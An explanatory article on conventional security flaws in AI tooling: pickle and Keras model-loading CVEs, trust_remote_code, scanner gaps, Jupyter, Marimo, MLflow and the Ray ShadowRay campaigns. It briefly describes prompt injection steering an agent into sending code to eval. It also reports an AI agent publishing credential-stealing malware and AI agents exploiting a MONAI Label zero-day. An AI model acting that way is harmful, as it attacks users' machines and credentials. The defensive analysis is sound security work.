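# Conventional software vulnerabilities in AI agent frameworks and development tools

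## The software and how its flaws are recorded

Companies build, test and run AI systems on ordinary software that moves data, answers network requests, stores files and passwords, and starts programs on a model's behalf. This software can have the same flaws as any other, and some of them let an outsider run commands on the machine that hosts it. A conventional vulnerability is such a flaw in the code around a model, as distinct from a failing of the model itself, such as a false or harmful answer. These flaws matter because the same machines hold the trained model, its test results and, increasingly, agents that act with little supervision.

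There is a great deal of this code, and much of it is new. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects and found that they depend on 11,508 packages, about 392 million lines in all. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, collected 688 AI infrastructure projects from GitHub, including 262 from 2025 and 124 from 2023. Of the 688 projects, 54% were for building and coordinating agents.

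### From training data to a working agent

Suppose a company trains a language model and sells it as an assistant. Programs such as Apache Kafka and Apache Airflow first collect documents and pass them on. Other programs clean the documents, and a data loader feeds them to the training program in batches. This software needs keys to the company's storage, and it often reads files from strangers on the web.

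Researchers try out ideas in notebooks, web pages in which they type code and see the output beneath it. A notebook server, usually Jupyter, runs the code on a machine with the data and graphics processors (GPUs) needed for training. The server is designed to run whatever code the user types, so anyone who gets into a session can do about as much as the researcher who opened it.

The training run uses a library such as PyTorch. A pipeline tool such as Kubeflow or Airflow starts the steps in order, so it can launch jobs on the company's machines. An experiment tracker such as MLflow records the settings and results of each run, and a model registry stores checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model for most purposes. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that two runs of the same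 training procedure produce different weights. Nobody can therefore check a suspicious checkpoint by repeating the training and comparing the results, and the tracker's record is the only authoritative account of where the checkpoint came from.

An evaluation harness such as HELM tests a model before release by giving it tasks and scoring its answers. For programming tasks, the harness runs the code the model writes. The harness needs access to the model and usually to the correct answers.

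Serving software such as vLLM, Ray Serve or Ollama loads a model's weights onto GPUs and answers requests. A gateway may sit in front of it, routing each request to one of several models or providers and storing the API keys for all of them. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), an intruder who finds a serving machine without a login can use its expensive computing time and copy or corrupt its models. A configuration file left on the open web can also expose the API keys.

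A language model by itself only produces text. An agent framework, such as the well-known LangChain, connects the model to tools, memory and other models so that it can carry out tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists web browsers, code interpreters, file systems and payment services among the tools that agents call. A coding agent reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands, commonly with the programmer's own permissions. Because of this access, developers use sandboxes, which are restricted environments meant to limit what the code or agent inside them can reach. How much a sandbox limits depends on what its owner connects to it, and one that has an open network connection and contains a cloud key restricts little.

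All of these rest on build systems, which turn source code into installed software. Cesarano and Monperrus note that these systems hold credentials for package registries, model registries and production machines. A single build system may publish a company's packages, export its model checkpoints and deploy its servers.

### A calculator with a flaw

A programmer building a small web service that does arithmetic might use eval, a built-in function in Python, the most common language in AI software. Eval runs a line of text as Python code and returns the result, so a visitor who types 2 + 3 gets 5. The programmer could instead write a parser, a routine that recognises numbers, operators and brackets and rejects everything else, but the version with eval passes every test that anyone thinks to write.

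Python's eval evaluates any Python expression, including one that reads a file or starts another program. If a visitor sends such an expression, the service executes it with whatever permissions the service has. The calculator therefore has a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its security rules were meant to forbid. Those rules can be unwritten. Nobody wrote one against visitors reading the server's files, but the definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) covers violations of "an explicit or implicit security policy". This flaw allows remote code execution (RCE), which means running commands of one's own choice on someone else's machine over a network.

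The mistake occurs at a trust boundary, the point where a system must check input before acting on it. Here, that boundary lies between the visitor's text and the Python interpreter. If a programmer runs a script alone on her own input, the same call to eval crosses no boundary, because she could have run the commands anyway. A tool can therefore become vulnerable without any change to its code when someone puts it on a network.

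MITRE's *CWE-95* names this weakness eval injection. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a standard catalogue of types of software weakness hosted by MITRE, an American non-profit. GCVE's *CWE-95* recommends avoiding eval if possible and accepting only input that strictly conforms to a list of what is allowed. An automatic code checker can find the eval call, and the rule in Astral's *suspicious-eval-usage (S307)* suggests a safer function that takes plain values and raises an error for anything else. The calculator would still need its parser, because a sum is not a plain value.

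Other weaknesses also arise when a component does more with its input than the programmer intended. Deserialization rebuilds a program's objects from stored or transmitted bytes, and in some formats those bytes can specify code to run during the rebuilding. Path traversal lets a supplied file name reach outside the intended folder, so a request for a picture can return a password file. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an outsider chooses an address and the server fetches it, which is serious because the server can often reach internal machines that the outsider cannot. All of these weaknesses are older than language models, and Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, found no new type of code weakness in the advisories they studied.

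### From private report to public record

Someone who finds the calculator's flaw would normally report it privately to the maintainers. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the maintainers do not know of it or have not fixed it. The finder and the maintainers often agree on an embargo, which means they keep the flaw secret while the maintainers prepare a fix. No central authority imposes embargoes, and the CVE Program leaves disclosure policy to its participants.

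The flaw then gets a CVE, the public identifier for one known vulnerability. Software makers, open-source projects, research groups and others can obtain the right to assign CVEs, and the organisation closest to the product, often its maker, gets the first chance to do so. If the flaw is already public and that organisation declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides. MITRE serves as an assigner of last resort, but publishes no record of a flaw that is still secret. An identifier can therefore stay reserved for some time with no public details. Once the assigning organisation discloses the flaw, it must publish the record within 72 hours. The record must name at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw, and should give the fixed versions.

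Some of the program's rules affect what its list shows about AI software. A flaw in shared code gets one identifier no matter how many products contain that code, so a search for a product's name can miss flaws in its parts. An incomplete fix may get a second identifier, which makes one mistake look like two. Software that was never publicly available should get no identifiers, so an AI company's in-house training and testing code almost never appears in the list, whatever its quality. Assigners must not reject a flaw merely because it is in an AI product. When the maker and the finder disagree about whether something is a flaw, the record can be tagged "disputed".

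The maintainers publish an advisory, a notice to users, with the fix or sometimes before it. According to Shifat and colleagues, a GitHub advisory lists the affected packages and version ranges, a severity rating and the CWE types. It has no field to show whether a language model played any part.

Severity usually appears as a CVSS score from 0 to 10, and it matters who supplied it. Until April 2026, the American standards institute NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, scored every CVE submitted to it. It no longer routinely does so when the organisation that assigned the CVE has already provided a score (NIST, 2026). Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the backlog kept growing even though NIST's analysts processed a record of nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025. They now give priority to flaws that attackers are known to use. They also prioritise flaws in critical software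 and in software that the federal government uses, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports. For a young agent framework, the only score may well be its maker's.

A patch protects only the users who install it, and some flaws need patching urgently. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) since 2021. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. An attack on a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract intruders, counts as evidence, but scanning the internet for vulnerable machines or a researcher's demonstration does not. An independent tracker, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, counted 1,814 entries in early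 December 2026. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that attackers aren't using it, because flaws without a CVE or a remedy don't qualify.

A directive that CISA (2026) issued on June 10, 2026 requires federal agencies to consider four things when they patch a flaw: whether it is in the KEV catalogue, whether the machine faces the public, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and how much control the attack would give them. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS score. They have three days to patch flaws with the most dangerous combinations of these factors, and must also look for signs that somebody got in before the patch, because a patch rarely removes an intruder. The calculator would rank near the top once anyone had exploited it, because it is open to the public and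 a script could attack it.

### Misconfiguration, malicious packages and prompt injection

Outsiders can also take over a machine whose software has no vulnerability. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but its documented setting for several users opens it to the whole network. Ray, which spreads work over many machines, has a control panel without a login, and its documentation makes the operator responsible for putting a firewall in front of it. *InferD* (2026) gives both examples and cites a survey of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services in which missing logins were widespread. Omitting the firewall is a misconfiguration, because the code works as the manual describes.

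Insecure settings can be hard to distinguish from vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's rules, an insecure default setting should normally count as a vulnerability, but it need not if it is well documented and widely known. A documented change that an authorised user makes should not count. On this reading, Ollama's network setting is not a vulnerability, while people argue about cases like Ray's control panel.

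A malicious package does harm by design rather than by mistake, and the victim installs it. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to Python's public package index. It had the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch's test builds, and the standard installer preferred the public copy (*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, 2025). Early in 2026 attackers targeted a real product, the gateway library LiteLLM. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, a compromised component in its build system let them publish a release that stole cloud credentials and other secrets. The CVE rules exclude general-purpose code that is malicious by design but allow an identifier for a genuine product that someone has tampered with, so the malicious LiteLLM release could qualify and torchtriton probably could not.

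A vulnerability, a misconfiguration and a malicious package can all let a stranger run commands with a server's permissions, and the damage depends on what those permissions cover. If the calculator's server holds a cloud key, an intruder might get it through eval, through an unprotected control panel, or through a malicious package that the programmer installed. Each problem needs its own fix. Someone has to patch eval, protect the control panel with a login or a firewall, and find and remove the package. In every case the owner should assume the key has been stolen and replace it.

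Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction, such as a sentence on a web page that tells an agent to forward its user's files. It can work without any malfunction in conventional software. A parser can tell a sum from a command because arithmetic has a strict grammar, but a language model receives instructions and data together in ordinary language, and no parser reliably separates them. The outcome depends on whether the model complies and which tools it can use. A model without tools can do little more than give a distorted answer, while an agent with a command line may run a stranger's commands, as the calculator did.

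Prompt injection can also supply the input that exploits a conventional vulnerability. If an agent does arithmetic by sending expressions to a calculator tool that passes them to eval, hostile text in a document can lead the model to send code instead, and eval will execute it. Replacing eval with a parser that accepts only arithmetic would stop this attack, even if the model still followed the hostile text.

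## Model and data files that run code when opened

A downloaded model can run code when opened, though people usually think of it as a very large set of numbers. For years, most researchers saved models with pickle, a format that comes with Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer carries out on loading, so opening a stranger's file means running that stranger's instructions. Python's official *pickle* documentation warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

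### How pickle rebuilds an object

A model in a running program is a set of linked objects, including layers, their settings and their tables of weights, and two layers may share one table. Pickle saves these objects as a series of instructions for rebuilding them. On loading, an interpreter inside Python follows the instructions, keeping intermediate results in a pile called a stack. One kind of instruction puts a number or a piece of text on the stack. Another looks up a function by name, imports the module that contains it and puts the function on the stack. Another takes a function and its inputs off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. When the interpreter reaches the stop instruction, the object on top of the stack is the finished model.

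Ordinary models need those function calls. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a table whose weights are in a separate file. The pickle names a function that reads the weights, and the loader calls it. But the interpreter has no way to distinguish the functions a model needs from other functions. A pickle file holds a function's name rather than its code, but this offers little protection because Python already includes functions that start other programs. The call happens during loading, so inspecting the finished object is too late. The mistake resembles the calculator's use of eval, except that the untrusted input is a file instead of a visitor's sum. Its catalogue name is deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502).

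Pickle suited machine learning because it came with Python and could save almost any object without a custom file format. PyTorch's save and load functions were built on it. The weakness also affects communication between processes, since some model-serving software uses pickled objects for that.

### A format that holds only numbers

In September 2022 Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, released an alternative called safetensors. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies that a file begins with eight bytes that give the length of the header that follows. The header is written in JSON, a plain text format for names and values, and lists each table's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the numbers.

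Take a 2-by-2 table called w, with 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second, stored as 32-bit numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the data take 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 bytes. The header can be this line:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

The line has 57 characters, so the first eight bytes hold the number 57 and the whole file is 8 + 57 + 16 = 81 bytes, or slightly more if the program that writes it pads the header with spaces. The offsets are measured from the start of the data, and the second one is just after the last byte. The numbers are stored row by row, so the 3 occupies bytes 8 to 11. A second table would start at offset 16.

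To load this file, a program reads the length, parses the header, confirms that the shape and number type account for 16 bytes, and copies those bytes. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything. It also forbids overlaps and gaps between tables, and the library rejects headers above 100 MB, which could otherwise exhaust a machine's memory. A programmer can still make a mistake in the loader, but its small size leaves less room for one. According to Hugging Face's comparison, the library has about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for the older HDF5 format. Safetensors also cut the time to load the large language model BLOOM onto eight GPUs from ten minutes to 45 seconds. Many leading models now use it by default, according to *CryptoTensors* (2025), and Hugging Face contributed it to the Linux Foundation in March 2026 (PyTorch, *Safetensors*).

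A file that runs no code when loaded can still carry malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models in GGUF, a data-only format popular for running language models on personal computers. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows program after the last table of weights. The attacker later altered the chat template, the text that the software wraps around each prompt, so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program. A person or an agent still had to run the command. The five models were downloaded 2,428 times, but a download does not necessarily mean that a machine was infected.

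### PyTorch's restricted loading

PyTorch could not abandon pickle without making years of saved checkpoints unreadable, so its developers limited what the interpreter may do. In 2022 they added an option, weights_only, that makes the loader accept only a short list of functions and classes needed to rebuild tables of numbers. In November 2024, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that the option, which users had until then had to turn on themselves, would be on by default from version 2.6. The announcement mentions an attack in which a ByteDance intern put malicious code into checkpoints to disrupt training on a large cluster, so files from inside a company can be dangerous too. Under the new default, plain weights load as before. A file that contains a whole model object fails to load unless the user turns the restriction off, and some other objects load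 only after the user adds their types to the list.

Restricted mode had a serious flaw, CVE-2025-32434. Ji'an Zhou showed that a crafted file could run commands even with the option on. PyTorch's security documentation had described the mode as safe, according to the advisory text in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, so careful users who turned it on had reason to think it protected them. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. One change to the code stops restricted loading from passing a file to PyTorch's separate loader for compiled models. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a publication date of April 18, 2025 and a CVSS score of 9.3 on the current version of the scale, or 9.8 on the previous one.

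Zhou found a second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which became public on January 27, 2026 with a score of 8.8. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), the restricted loader did not properly check some instructions or the declared sizes of stored data. A crafted checkpoint could therefore corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code without naming a forbidden function. Version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. One of those packages is version 2.6.0, which fixed the first flaw.

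### Keras and text files that name functions

Keras, another widely used library for building neural networks, moved away from pickle more thoroughly. Its current format describes a model's structure in JSON, and a setting called safe_mode, on by default, blocks Python code embedded in the file. But to build the model's components, Keras looked up Python modules and functions by the names given in the file. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that Keras barely checked those names, so a file could make it call functions unrelated to neural networks, even in safe mode.

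CVE-2025-1550, a code injection flaw in Keras, was published on March 11, 2025. It scores 7.3 (high) on the current CVSS scale and 9.8 (critical) on the previous one. Sources disagree about which versions are affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) lists versions from 3.0.0 up to, but not including, 3.8.0, while the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading*, gives 3.9 as the fixed version, as do Digregorio and colleagues. A user who relied on INCIBE's record would wrongly conclude that version 3.8 is safe.

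Keras 3.9 limited the lookup to trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. Digregorio and colleagues then showed that functions inside Keras were enough to run code, and the maintainers had to add further checks. The researchers also found that safe mode had no effect on files in the older HDF5 format, and that Keras gave no warning. Google's security team declined to treat that as a vulnerability and told them, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." The Keras maintainers fixed it anyway in version 3.11.3, and OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) records it as CVE-2025-9905. Fixes like these can take years to reach everyone. The researchers found that people were still downloading Keras 2 releases from 2023 more often than most newer Keras 3 releases.

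The same team found three flaws in Skops, a library that also uses JSON and is meant to be a secure replacement for pickle. A format's safety therefore depends more on how much a file can make the loader do than on whether it looks like data. ONNX, an exchange format for models, allows only a limited set of mathematical operations, which leaves an attacker few options. This limit also means that ONNX cannot represent many models and is poorly suited to further training.

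Names such as "safe mode" affect how safe people feel running code. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had shared or loaded models how comfortable they would be running certain lines of code. Average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. The change was large, though the sample was small and recruited partly through social media.

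### Code supplied by the repository

A safetensors file stores a model's weights but not the code needed to run the model. When a laboratory invents a new kind of layer, it can put the Python code for that layer in the model's repository until a standard library includes it. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such code if the user sets the option trust_remote_code, and PyTorch Hub has a similar option, trust_repo. The code then has all the permissions of the user's own programs, whatever format the weights are in.

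Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted these repositories on five sites. They found 36,697 among the 2,107,935 on Hugging Face, or 1.74%, compared with 4.65% on ModelScope. All 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub had their own code. None of the five sites fully sandboxed such code. The researchers also read about 600 discussions among developers. Some developers believed that the option only allowed the library to read a model's description. Others confused it with pinning, which means loading only one exact version of a repository. A user who trusts a repository without pinning it also trusts any code that its owner, or someone who steals the owner's account, adds later.

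The option protects users only if the library always enforces it. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three CVEs in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. PyTorch used to run code from unfamiliar repositories by default after only a warning, but since version 2.11 it has asked for confirmation first.

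Attackers already distribute malware this way. On November 24, 2026, an AI agent published what looked like a small Llama model on Hugging Face. It contained code that stole passwords and keys from anyone who loaded it with trust_remote_code on. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the code ran on the agent's machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's keys. Five hours later the same account offered a model that had no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and the security company JFrog investigated and found no real victims. Dataset repositories can also contain loading scripts. Digregorio and colleagues cite three months of monitoring on Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models and several poisoned dataset scripts.

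### Why scanners miss files

Hugging Face scans uploaded files. A typical pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and checks the functions they name against a list of dangerous ones. No such list is complete, because Python's libraries contain a huge number of functions and a harmless-looking one may call a dangerous one. The scanner must also interpret a file exactly as the loader will. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) studies discrepancies between implementations of pickle, which can lead a scanner to approve something other than what the loader runs.

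Kellas and colleagues compared two scanners with two restricted loaders on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. One loader was PyTorch's, and the other was their own, PickleBall, which analyses the source code of a model's library to find the functions that library's models need and permits only those.

| Tool | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 9 | 16 |
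| ModelTracer (scanner) | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |

Earlier scanning projects had found 82 of the 84 malicious files, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that nobody has noticed. The restricted loaders can still be vulnerable despite the zeros, as the two PyTorch flaws show. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, which is roughly what happened to Keras after its first fix.

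Scanners also raise false alarms. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Their own scanner follows how a file uses each function instead of judging the function by its name. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, though they built that test set themselves and included attacks of their own design.

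Digregorio and colleagues tested Hugging Face's scanners by uploading, with the company's permission, a working demonstration of each of their six Keras and Skops flaws several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled three "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished scanning the sixth. The two "Safe" files were in a format that none of the scanners supported. The site also labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold code. Of the 53 people in the survey, 39 said that scanning by a site like Hugging Face made them more comfortable about loading shared models.

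### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues measured the use of pickle on Hugging Face at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. They looked at every repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month (2,296 at the start and 16,661 at the end) and identified formats by file extension. In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle file. Those repositories had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from about 500 million two years earlier. That total overstates how often people load pickles, because about 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors. Repositories with only pickle models accounted for more than 400 million.

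Qin and colleagues more recently found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because the earlier study included popular models of any age and this one included only new models. Together, the figures suggest that people who publish new models have largely stopped using pickle files, while older files remain in heavy use. Still, the most popular new repository containing a pickle file, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

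### The case for executable formats

The most practical reason to keep pickle is that many useful models exist only in that format, and conversion sometimes fails. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models and found that PyTorch's restricted loading would reject at least one model in 219 of them (15.4%). Some library maintainers respond to complaints by turning the restriction off for everyone. The text-processing library flair does this in its own loading function, so its users have to depend on scanners.

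In the test on 252 harmless files, all 95 that PyTorch's restricted mode rejected came from four of the 16 libraries: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. PickleBall loaded 17 of flair's 18 models and 10 of PyAnnote's 14, but only 19 of the 63 YOLO models. The maintainers of these libraries could therefore prevent many of the rejections by changing how they save models, or by publishing a list of the functions their models need.

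Pickle is also convenient for saving more than weights, such as training settings. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file of training settings, even though the original models use safetensors. Such settings are mostly numbers and text, which JSON can store. Publishers also keep an old pickle copy beside the safetensors version for older software, and anyone who loads the pickle copy gets none of the benefit of safetensors.

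New architectures are harder to secure because they need new code, and no file format can make untrusted code safe. Many of the developers in the study by Siddiq and colleagues wanted library maintainers to add this code to the official library, which users already trust. That takes time, so a researcher who wants to try a model on the day of its release can instead read the code and pin the version she read, or run the model in a sandbox with no keys and no open network connection.

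## Notebook servers and machine-learning pipelines

A notebook server is designed to run whatever code reaches it, unlike a program that opens model files, which should not run untrusted code. The user types Python into a browser page, which sends it to the server. The server passes the code to a kernel, a process that executes it and keeps the session's variables in memory. The server then returns the output to the page, where it may appear as a number, a chart or formatted text. Jupyter and similar servers also offer a file browser and a terminal for running commands on the machine.

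A notebook server cannot distinguish malicious code from legitimate code, because ordinary research code also reads files, starts programs and connects to the network. It can only check who sent the code, so its security depends mostly on authentication. Jupyter normally uses a password or a token, a long random string that the browser must send. A flaw that only leaks the token can therefore be as serious as one that lets an attacker run code directly.

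### Jupyter

Before version 4.3, released in December 2016, Jupyter's notebook server started without a login unless the user set one up. It now creates a login token by default, but users can turn off the token check and open the server to the network. In the Qubitstrike campaign of 2023, criminals used exposed Jupyter servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal cloud keys. Updating the software does not protect a server that is configured to run without a login.

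Several flaws from 2026 affected servers that had login enabled. Two involve cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in someone else's browser as if it belonged to a trusted site. Notebooks are prone to this because their saved output can contain HTML. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-366*, Jupyter Server could display a notebook as a web page without isolating it from the rest of the site. If a logged-in user viewed an attacker's notebook this way, a script in its output could steal the user's token and run code in the kernel. The flaw scores 9.3 and is fixed in version 2.20.0. Vulners' *CVE-2026-40171 Jupyter Notebook and JupyterLab token theft via stored XSS* describes a similar flaw in a help feature. It affected Jupyter Notebook 7.0.0 to 7.5.5 and JupyterLab up to 4.5.6, and is fixed in 7.5.6 and 4.5.7 respectively. With either flaw, a malicious notebook could do harm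 before the user ran any of its code.

Three more Jupyter Server flaws became public on May 5, 2026. One of them, CVE-2026-35397, is a path traversal flaw with a score of 8.8. An administrator can limit the server to one folder, but according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-68* (2026), versions up to 2.17.0 also let a logged-in user into neighbouring folders whose names began with that folder's name. A user limited to "alice" could reach "alice-private". This hardly matters on a personal laptop, where someone who can run code can usually read those folders anyway, but it matters more on a shared server where the administrator relies on the limit to keep users apart.

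Browsers restrict what one site can do with another, and Jupyter lets an administrator exempt trusted sites by giving a pattern for their addresses. In CVE-2026-40110, the server did not require the whole address to match the pattern, so an attacker could register a domain that passed the check. Version 2.18.0 fixed this, according to a Debian notice in The Mail Archive. The third flaw, recorded in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-40934* (2026), kept login cookies valid after a password reset because the secret they relied on never changed. An owner who reset the password after a break-in might have wrongly believed the intruder was locked out.

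### Marimo

Marimo is a newer open-source notebook for Python. On April 8, 2026, its maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-39987, a flaw with a severity score of 9.3. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Marimo checked the user's login on its other live connections but not on the one that opens a terminal, so anyone who could reach the server could get a command line on it without a password. The maintainers listed versions up to 0.20.4 as affected and fixed the flaw in 0.23.0. It is unclear whether the releases in between are affected, so 0.23.0 is the earliest version known to include the fix.

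The security company Sysdig saw the first attack 9 hours and 41 minutes after the disclosure, according to Paganini (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987*. The attacker stole credentials in less than three minutes. Nobody had published code for exploiting the flaw, but the advisory named the unprotected connection, which was probably enough for a skilled attacker. Raj, Kennedy and Staicu (2026), in *Root in One Request*, estimated that only tens to hundreds of Marimo servers might remain exposed, but the small number of targets evidently did not deter attackers. A team that installed updates once a week could easily have been too late.

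### MLflow and other pipeline tools

An experiment tracker mainly stores records, so unlike a notebook server it does not need to run a visitor's code. But the record of a training run includes the location of the run's files, which may be a local folder or cloud storage, and the user's program often supplies that location. When the tracker later fetches the files, it must check that it should be reading from that location. Failing to check a file path results in path traversal, and failing to check a web address results in server-side request forgery.

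Before MLflow version 2.2.1, released in 2023, anyone who could send requests to an MLflow server might have been able to read files elsewhere on the machine. Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-64849, a critical request forgery flaw, in August 2026. They made MLflow servers send requests to internal addresses and stole credentials and other secrets. Cloud machines are especially vulnerable to this kind of attack because many can get temporary access keys from an internal address that outsiders cannot reach.

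Access control has long been optional in MLflow, and many teams have relied on a private network instead. Anyone on that network may then be able to read and change MLflow's records. An intruder might replace a checkpoint and edit the record of its origin, and retraining the model would not reveal the swap.

Attackers have also exploited flaws in other pipeline software. In September 2026 CISA added a flaw in Kestra, an open-source job scheduler, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists it in the same batch as a flaw in the gateway LiteLLM. In November CISA flagged a zero-day in MONAI Label, a server for labelling medical images for training. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), AI agents had used the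 flaw to get a command line with full administrator rights.

### The dispute over Ray

Ray runs a Python program across a cluster of machines. Companies use it to prepare data and to train and serve models, and its users include Uber, Amazon and OpenAI. A user sends a command through Ray's job interface, and Ray runs it on the cluster. Until November 2025 the open-source version had no login, so anyone who could connect to that interface could run commands on the cluster.

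In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. One of them, CVE-2023-48022, was the lack of authentication on the job interface, which received a severity score of 9.8. According to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*, Bishop Fox's researcher said that an attacker needed only a network connection and little skill.

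Anyscale fixed the other four but denied that this one was a vulnerability "or even a bug". In its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), it argued that Ray is meant to run any code its users send, so a person who can reach the job interface gains no new power by sending some. It placed the security boundary outside the cluster and held operators responsible for keeping untrusted machines from connecting. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect the network around the cluster. It accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of security.

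Researchers at the security company Oligo replied that many operators did not know they had to build that boundary. Their report, *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, points to ready-made setup files that made the control panel accept connections from any network, and to official deployment guides that encouraged people to expose it. Industry experts they spoke to had not heard of the job interface. The researchers also blamed the "disputed" tag on the CVE. Many security scanners skip disputed entries, and Google's vulnerability database did not list the flaw, so a company could scan its systems and get no warning.

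Anyscale's point about privileges is sound for authorized users of the cluster, who cross no trust boundary, like a programmer who runs eval on her own input. It does not apply to a stranger who gets in because of a firewall mistake and was never meant to run anything. Both sides agreed that strangers should be kept out, and Oligo's researchers later wrote that the design is safe on a trusted network. The two sides disagreed about whether the software should help if the operator fails to keep strangers out, and the answer depends a good deal on how often that happens.

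### The ShadowRay campaigns

Oligo reported the first attacks in March 2024 and called them ShadowRay. It found hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines. Most of the clusters it identified had cryptocurrency miners or hidden remote access installed. The intruders could also reach database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some clusters held Hugging Face tokens with permission to overwrite a company's published models, so an attack could have spread to people who downloaded them.

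Some of Oligo's figures are less certain. It said the attacks had lasted at least seven months, but the earliest miner it noticed dated from February 21, 2024. The longer period is based on internet records that show an address accepting connections from September 5, 2023. Oligo also estimated that the computing power attackers might have controlled could be worth almost a billion dollars, but it did not measure losses of that size. At $858,480 a year, the highest price it gives for one cloud machine, a billion dollars would pay for about 1,160 machines for a year.

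Another company, Censys, scanned the internet at the time and found only 315 machines with exposed Ray control panels (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). This may be compatible with Oligo's "thousands" of servers, because one control panel can command a large cluster.

Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured. With its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024), the company released a tool that tests whether outsiders can connect to a cluster. The tool helped only operators who ran it, and Anyscale acknowledged that it could miss an opening if the network redirected traffic in an unusual way.

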